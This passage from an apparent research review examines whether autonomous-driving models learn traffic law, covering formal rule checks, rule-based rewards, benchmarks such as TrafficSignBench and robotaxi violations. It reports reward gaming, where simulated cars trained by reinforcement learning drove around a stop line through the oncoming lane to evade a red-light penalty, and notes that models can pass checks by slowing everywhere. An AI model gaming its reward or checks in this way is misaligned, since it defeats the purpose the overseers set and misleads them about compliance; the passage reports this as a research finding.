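Fine-tuning on questions can also affect driving through the model's weights, though the evidence is mixed. It lowered some models' L2 errors and improved nuVLA's plans without any written reasoning, but these gains may not come from knowledge of the rules.

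In SimLingo, training on commentary and questions about the scene had no measurable effect on closed-loop driving. The driving score was 84.7 without language training and 84.4 with both commentary and questions, and repeated training runs varied by more than this difference. SimLingo also learned from 3.1 million samples of driving by a rule-based expert, which may have left little for the questions to add. Few of its questions would have required the rule knowledge that a theory test covers.

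Across the 13 models in CausalDriveBench, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the error of the planned path, with a correlation of about −0.1. The models differ in design and training, so this doesn't show how training on questions would affect any one of them.

All the edits described here changed a decision, such as "stop" or "turn left", and not the rule behind it. Suppose a researcher changed "the car on the right goes first" to "the car on the left goes first" and let the model finish its reasoning. For this edit to change the driving, the model would have to reach a new decision from the changed rule, and its path would have to follow that decision. The experiments so far have tested only whether the path follows the decision.

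Researchers could use the all-way stop to test both routes together by giving the four combinations of text and car position to a model trained on right-of-way questions and to a control model trained on other driving questions. If only the model trained on right-of-way questions waited for a car on its right and went ahead of a car on its left, regardless of the text, the questions would have changed its driving through the weights.

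## Measuring and training lawful driving directly

Neither a model's answers nor its L2 error shows whether its path obeys the traffic code. Researchers can test this by writing a traffic rule as a program that uses the positions, speeds and signals along a path to check whether the path breaks the rule. The same program can label paths for training, reward a model for keeping to the rule, or reject an unlawful plan before the car carries it out.

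### Writing the all-way stop as a check

Researchers often write such checks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It combines true-or-false statements, such as "the car is in the junction", with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and operators for time. The formula □p means p holds at every moment, and p U q means p holds until q becomes true. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates writing a rule as a formula from deciding what each term in the formula means in practice.

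*Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) lists the familiar rules on who goes first at an all-way stop, and adds that a driver who finds the junction empty may proceed. For a car e, the duty to stop and the order of priority could look like this:

- Stop: □¬enter(e) ∨ (¬enter(e) U stopped(e))
- Priority: □(enter(e) → no other car o is both present(o) and first(o))

The first formula means that the car either never enters the junction or does not enter until it has stopped. The terms need definitions:

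- enter(e): the front of car e crosses its stop line at this moment.
- stopped(e): car e is standing still just before its line.
- present(o): car o is at its own line or in the junction, and its route crosses the route of e.
- first(o): a_o < a_e − τ, or |a_o − a_e| ≤ τ and o is on the right of e. Here a_e and a_o are the times at which the two cars stopped, and τ is the longest gap that still counts as a tie.

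Suppose car e stops at 10.0 seconds, a car on its right stops at 10.3 seconds, and e enters at 11.5 seconds while the other car is still waiting. If τ is 0.2 seconds, e arrived first and its path is lawful. If τ is 0.5 seconds, the cars tied and the same path is a violation. The traffic rule gives no value for τ, so the programmer has to choose one.

The formulas also give odd results in some cases. If four cars arrive at a junction at the same time, each has another car on its right, so whichever moves first breaks the priority rule. A car that never moves passes both checks, because the rule about empty junctions permits a driver to go but doesn't require it. A compliance test therefore also needs to measure whether the car makes progress.

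### What is hard to formalise

Some rules depend on judgement. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes the UK Highway Code's stop-sign rule as requiring drivers to stop until there is a "safe gap". That term is easy to put in a formula, but someone still has to decide how many seconds or metres make a gap safe.

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turn the Highway Code's advice to adapt speed to the conditions into a formula:

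DS = min(SL_layout, SL_users, SL_weather, SL_visibility)

Each SL is a speed threshold for one kind of condition, and a car fails the check if it exceeds the lowest one. The required distance to the car in front is a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If the base distance is 20 metres and the factors are 1.5 for fog and 2 for a wet road, the required distance on a wet road is 40 metres with or without fog. A careful driver would probably leave more room if there were also fog. A model can therefore pass the check without driving at what a court would consider a reasonable speed.

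*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* handles exceptions by writing them into the condition of the rule, as in "if the line is solid and no police officer is directing traffic across it, do not cross". This works for exceptions that the programmer has thought of and that the car's sensors can detect. But if a driver at an all-way stop waves another through, the recorded positions don't include the gesture, so the check reports a violation.

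When one rule requires an action and another forbids it, every path breaks one of the two formulas. The checker then needs a priority ranking, like the one in DriveCombo, and any faults in that ranking become faults in the checker.

It can also be hard to determine which rules apply. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a language model, Qwen3-8B, match each one to a list of 227 traffic conditions. On its own, the model found 96% of the conditions that applied, but only 19% of its matches were correct. For example, it often linked provisions that merely mention traffic lights to intersections or crosswalks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct matches to 87%, but the model then missed 61% of the conditions that applied. A method that learns a separate prompt for each condition found 95% of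 the conditions that applied, and 76% of its matches were correct. These errors matter because a check that wrongly treats a rule as irrelevant will never report a violation of it.

Finally, many checks give only a pass or a fail, but violations differ in severity. Bogdoll and colleagues score speed as min(1, limit/speed), so a car driving at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone scores 0.91 and one driving at 100 km/h scores 0.5. Their score for following distance is the actual gap divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds. Grading works well for quantities like these but poorly for priority at a junction, where a driver either went out of turn or didn't.

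### What closed-loop tests count

CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route that a model completes by a penalty factor for infractions. A model scores 70 if it finishes every route with a penalty factor of 0.7, or if it commits no infractions but always stops after 70% of the route. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) therefore reports the two parts separately.

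*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports CARLA results for a short list of infractions: collisions, running red lights or stop signs, leaving the road and several ways of failing to finish the route. The list has no separate infraction for failing to yield to another driver at a junction, so a car that does this is penalized for it only if the cars collide.

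Even simple checks can give different results for the same path. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one of their models. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their training environment penalises a car only for touching the line during red, but CARLA also penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

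Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark built on CARLA, has 220 routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), each route is only about 150 metres long and contains one safety-critical scenario, and some of the towns are ones that models have seen in training. The benchmark's driving score combines progress and infractions in one number. SimLingo scored 85.94 on Bench2Drive, but its own comparison found about the same score without language training. The result therefore gives little support to Hu and colleagues, who cite it as a sign that language helps driving.

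Other tests also cover few rules. The nuPlan score omits traffic lights, stop signs and right of way. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) consider NAVSIM's single combined score too coarse for a detailed assessment. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software breaks the law, but counts only traffic-light, stop-sign and speeding violations.

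*DriveHierarchy* (2026) comes closer to comparing models' answers with their driving. It gives 15 vision-language models a series of question tests and adds 100 closed-loop driving scenarios, including intersections, yielding and roundabouts. However, its driving score combines route completion, safety and efficiency, so it does not measure compliance with the traffic code separately.

Ma and colleagues converted some DriveCombo scenes into closed-loop tests and ran two planners, UniAD and VAD, on fifteen short routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 45.81 on Bench2Drive to 27.59 on these routes, and VAD's fell from 42.35 to 26.68. Each planner succeeded on two of the fifteen routes (13.33%). Ma and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the complexity of the rules, but they use Bench2Drive's general measures and don't report which rules the planners broke.

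Neither planner had trained on questions about the traffic code. Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop test that compares the same model with and without such training. SimLingo's comparison is the nearest substitute, though it includes few rule questions.

### A closed-loop test for 34 traffic signs

TrafficSignBench covers many more rules. Smirnova and colleagues wrote automatic checks for 34 Russian traffic signs and grouped them into 29 types of scenario. They placed the signs on real street layouts from Moscow in the MetaDrive simulator and designed the traffic so that each rule would matter. At a yield sign, for example, a line of cars arrives on the main road just as the model's car does. In some other scenarios, a sign forbids the shortest route to the destination.

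A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so it can't score well by standing still. The table shows the results on 5,800 test scenes. IDM is a simple formula for following other cars, PPO and CaRL were trained by reinforcement learning, and PlanT-2 by imitation. In the last column, a program forced the planners to obey the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line.

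| Planner | Reaches destination | Obeys sign and reaches destination | Same measure, with forced compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4% | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1% | 5.9% | 67.3% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 72.3% | not tested |

CaRL reaches its destination almost three-quarters of the time but rarely does so lawfully, so general driving ability is a poor guide to compliance here. The ordinary planners had no explicit access to the rules, though, which makes their low scores less damning. A planner given no information about a "no entry" sign can't be expected to avoid the road behind it.

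PlanT-2's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after Smirnova and colleagues gave it the signs as input and fine-tuned it on about 29,000 lawful paths. To test whether it used the signs, they hid each sign's identity but left an object in its place. Across 580 scenes, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. Compliance at crosswalks stayed at 100%, probably because the road markings and pedestrians remained visible. The overall drop is strong evidence that the sign determined the path, and no study of question training has shown this.

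It's less clear how often the fine-tuned planner breaks the law. It disobeyed the target sign in 3.4% of scenes in the full test, but in the 580 scenes it disobeyed it in 9.7%, even with the signs visible. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two analyses may count violations differently.

The test streets were new to the planner, but the 29 types of scenario were not, so the result doesn't show that it could follow an unfamiliar sign. The simulator also supplies each sign's meaning directly, so the planner doesn't have to recognise it in an image. No vision-language-action model has been tested on the benchmark.

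### Labelling candidate paths with rules

Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, use checks to create training labels. Their motion predictor, SHIFT, chooses among 415 fixed candidate paths. It learns in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, receives a traffic rule in plain language and information about the nuScenes map software. It writes a Python function that checks a path against the rule.
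2. Human experts review the function and run it on a sample traffic scene.
3. The accepted functions label every candidate path in each training scene as compliant or not, and SHIFT learns to predict these labels.
4. SHIFT then trains on the paths that vehicles actually took. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the weights it learned in step 3, especially those that the rule labels determined most firmly.

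The penalty still lets SHIFT learn that drivers sometimes break rules. The four rules are to stay within the road, stop at red lights, yield at stop and yield signs, and give way to pedestrians at crossings. The table shows the errors over six seconds for the path that SHIFT rated most likely. The last column gives the average rank of the candidate path closest to the real one, where 1 is best.

| Rules used in training | Average error | Final error | Rank |
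|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 m | 9.57 m | 12.73 |
| Staying within the road | 4.25 m | 9.63 m | 12.34 |
| The three stopping and yielding rules | 4.10 m | 9.28 m | 12.10 |
| All four | 4.15 m | 9.23 m | 11.52 |

Adding the rules reduced SHIFT's average error by less than 2% and its final error by almost 4%. With the rules, SHIFT's average error was 4.15 metres, 16% lower than the 4.92 metres of CoverNet, the older predictor it builds on. SHIFT achieves about nine-tenths of that improvement without any rules, so the improvement comes mainly from how it handles uncertainty.

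Rules helped more when data was scarce. With a tenth of the training data, they lowered the average error of a simpler version of the model by 6%, from 5.00 to 4.69 metres. They also lowered its error by 3.5% when it trained in Boston and predicted traffic in Singapore, or the reverse, compared with about 2% within one city. This is modest evidence that rule labels help a model in unfamiliar places.

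All these figures measure agreement with recorded drivers. Manas and colleagues don't report how many of the predicted paths run a red light, so the effect on compliance is unknown. They found that the language model had trouble with rules that depend on timing. A function that checks only where a path goes would reject the path of a car that waits for a pedestrian and then drives over the crossing. Rules about the order of arrival at an all-way stop would be even harder to handle.

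### Rewarding a model for obeying rules

In reinforcement learning, a check can supply the reward. Dagda and colleagues first trained a small vision-language-action model on about 20,000 images from CARLA, with the actions of an automated expert driver as the target. The model then proposed four actions for each scene, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Three checks covered speed, following distance, and yielding to pedestrians and cyclists. The reward for an action was:

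R = (average of the active checks) + 0.05 × (share passed) − (distance from the expert's action)²

Each active check counts +1 if the action passes and −1 if it fails. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, all three checks are active, and the expert keeps the throttle at 0.5. An action that copies the expert passes two checks and scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.37. An action that steers the same way but releases the throttle passes all three and scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80. The model therefore learns to yield instead of copying the expert.

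After reinforcement learning, the model passed 97.6% of the checks on about 3,600 images kept out of training, up from 92.9%. On icy roads, it passed the speed check 100% of the time, up from 43.6%. Before reinforcement learning, it never slowed down when the yielding rule applied, and afterwards the best version always did. But yielding checks can make up at most about 7% of the total, because the original model failed all of them and still passed 92.9% overall. The largest improvement was therefore measured on a small part of the test.

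Dagda and colleagues removed one check at a time from the reward to see what each contributed. The table shows how often the resulting models failed each check.

| Checks in the reward | Yielding | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

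They conclude that each check mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The results for following distance support this, but those for yielding do not, because removing the speed check increased failures to yield almost as much as removing the yielding check. If these percentages refer to scenes where the rule applied, a model trained with no reward for yielding still yielded 94% of the time, whereas before reinforcement learning it never yielded.

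General caution is a likely explanation. Slowing down helps a car pass all three checks, and a car passes the yielding check if it begins to slow, even if it doesn't stop before the crossing. On straight roads, the best version braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for two other versions trained by reinforcement learning. Further practice at copying the expert may also have helped, since the average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%. Training a model with the same penalty for departing from the expert, but without the rule checks, would show how much the rules mattered.

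Training and testing also use the same checks, and the same vision-language model detects pedestrians and road conditions for both. If it misses a pedestrian, the yielding check doesn't apply, and the driving model gets no penalty for driving on. The test is open-loop as well.

Sisask and colleagues found a clear case of reward gaming in closed-loop driving. They trained cars in a simulator where all cars followed the same policy, and penalised them for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars went around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for 16% of the red-light violations that the team examined.

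The cars received no reward for stopping at stop signs, but they had learned to avoid collisions. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, there was no other vehicle they needed to interact with. In another 24%, they stopped for another car but in the wrong place, and in 14% they failed to stop and created a danger. So a car can learn much of the purpose of a traffic rule without being taught the rule, while still breaking it as written. This learned behavior isn't fully reliable, though. Two of the collisions in CARLA happened because the car didn't yield at a four-way stop.

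Closed-loop reinforcement learning can greatly improve general driving. *CLEAR* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models and reports better results on every measure for long CARLA routes, all of which earlier models had failed. *CRAFT* (2026) fine-tunes planners with a reward for progress and penalties for infractions, and tests them on Bench2Drive, whose score also combines progress and infraction penalties. Such a reward provides no incentive to obey rules that aren't on the list of infractions.

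### Checking the plan while driving

A run-time check leaves the model as it is and changes or rejects its plan, as DriveReg does with coarse actions. In TrafficSignBench, forcing compliance raised CaRL's rate of lawful arrivals from 2.9% to 80.0% and cut its collision rate from 21% to 13%. Planners under such constraints obeyed the signs in 94% to 98% of scenes. Most of their remaining failures were in reaching the destination, since a planner forced to avoid a road still has to find another route.

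These planners had direct access to the rule being tested. A real car would first have to detect the sign and work out which rules apply. Jian and colleagues built a system that does this from map data and the car's perception. They used it to add legal requirements to maps of nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China, and tried it in the field as an onboard compliance monitor.

Jian and colleagues also list violations by vehicles on public roads. A driverless Waymo taxi reportedly stopped illegally and blocked emergency crews, and a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. During a trial in China, Tesla's driver-assistance system was linked to repeated violations of lane and signal rules. They argue that such failures occur mainly because models learn to drive from data without anything like a knowledge exam. The incidents can't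 establish this, because a car may also stop in an intersection after misreading the scene or through excessive caution. The list also doesn't show how often violations occur, and Waymo alone completed over 14 million trips in 2025.

### Compared with question training

The main advantage of question training is its coverage. The table compares it with the direct methods.

| Method | Rules covered so far | Work needed for a new rule | How a model can score well without learning the rule |
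|---|---|---|---|
| Question training | Handbooks and traffic codes from many countries | A language model writes questions, and people or models check them | Choosing cautious or familiar answers |
| Rule-labelled paths | Four in SHIFT | Experts check a generated function, and the model trains again | Predicting that cars stand still |
| Rule-based rewards | Three in the work by Dagda and colleagues | Experts define the terms and thresholds, and the model trains again | Slowing down everywhere, or driving around a stop line |
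| Run-time checks | 34 signs in TrafficSignBench | Experts write a check and a constraint | The model doesn't need to learn the rule |

A check takes more work to write than a question, but it can then evaluate any number of paths. A mistake in a check also has wider effects than a wrongly marked answer, which affects only one question. For example, a badly drawn stop line affects every red light of that kind in training.

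The methods differ most when a new rule appears. A run-time check can apply it as soon as someone has written and tested the code. Models trained on labels or rewards need further training. There is little evidence on how they would behave without it, though the model that Dagda and colleagues trained without a reward for yielding usually yielded anyway. A cautious model would still fail on a new rule that requires it to act, such as a minimum speed. Question training might prepare a model to follow a new rule from its text alone, but none of the published driving tests covers this.

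A language model's knowledge of the traffic code can also be useful even if learning to answer questions about it doesn't improve the model's driving. In SHIFT, Llama 3.3 writes the rule as code, which experts can test before it influences the separate model that predicts paths. This approach works only for rules that people can express as reliable checks.
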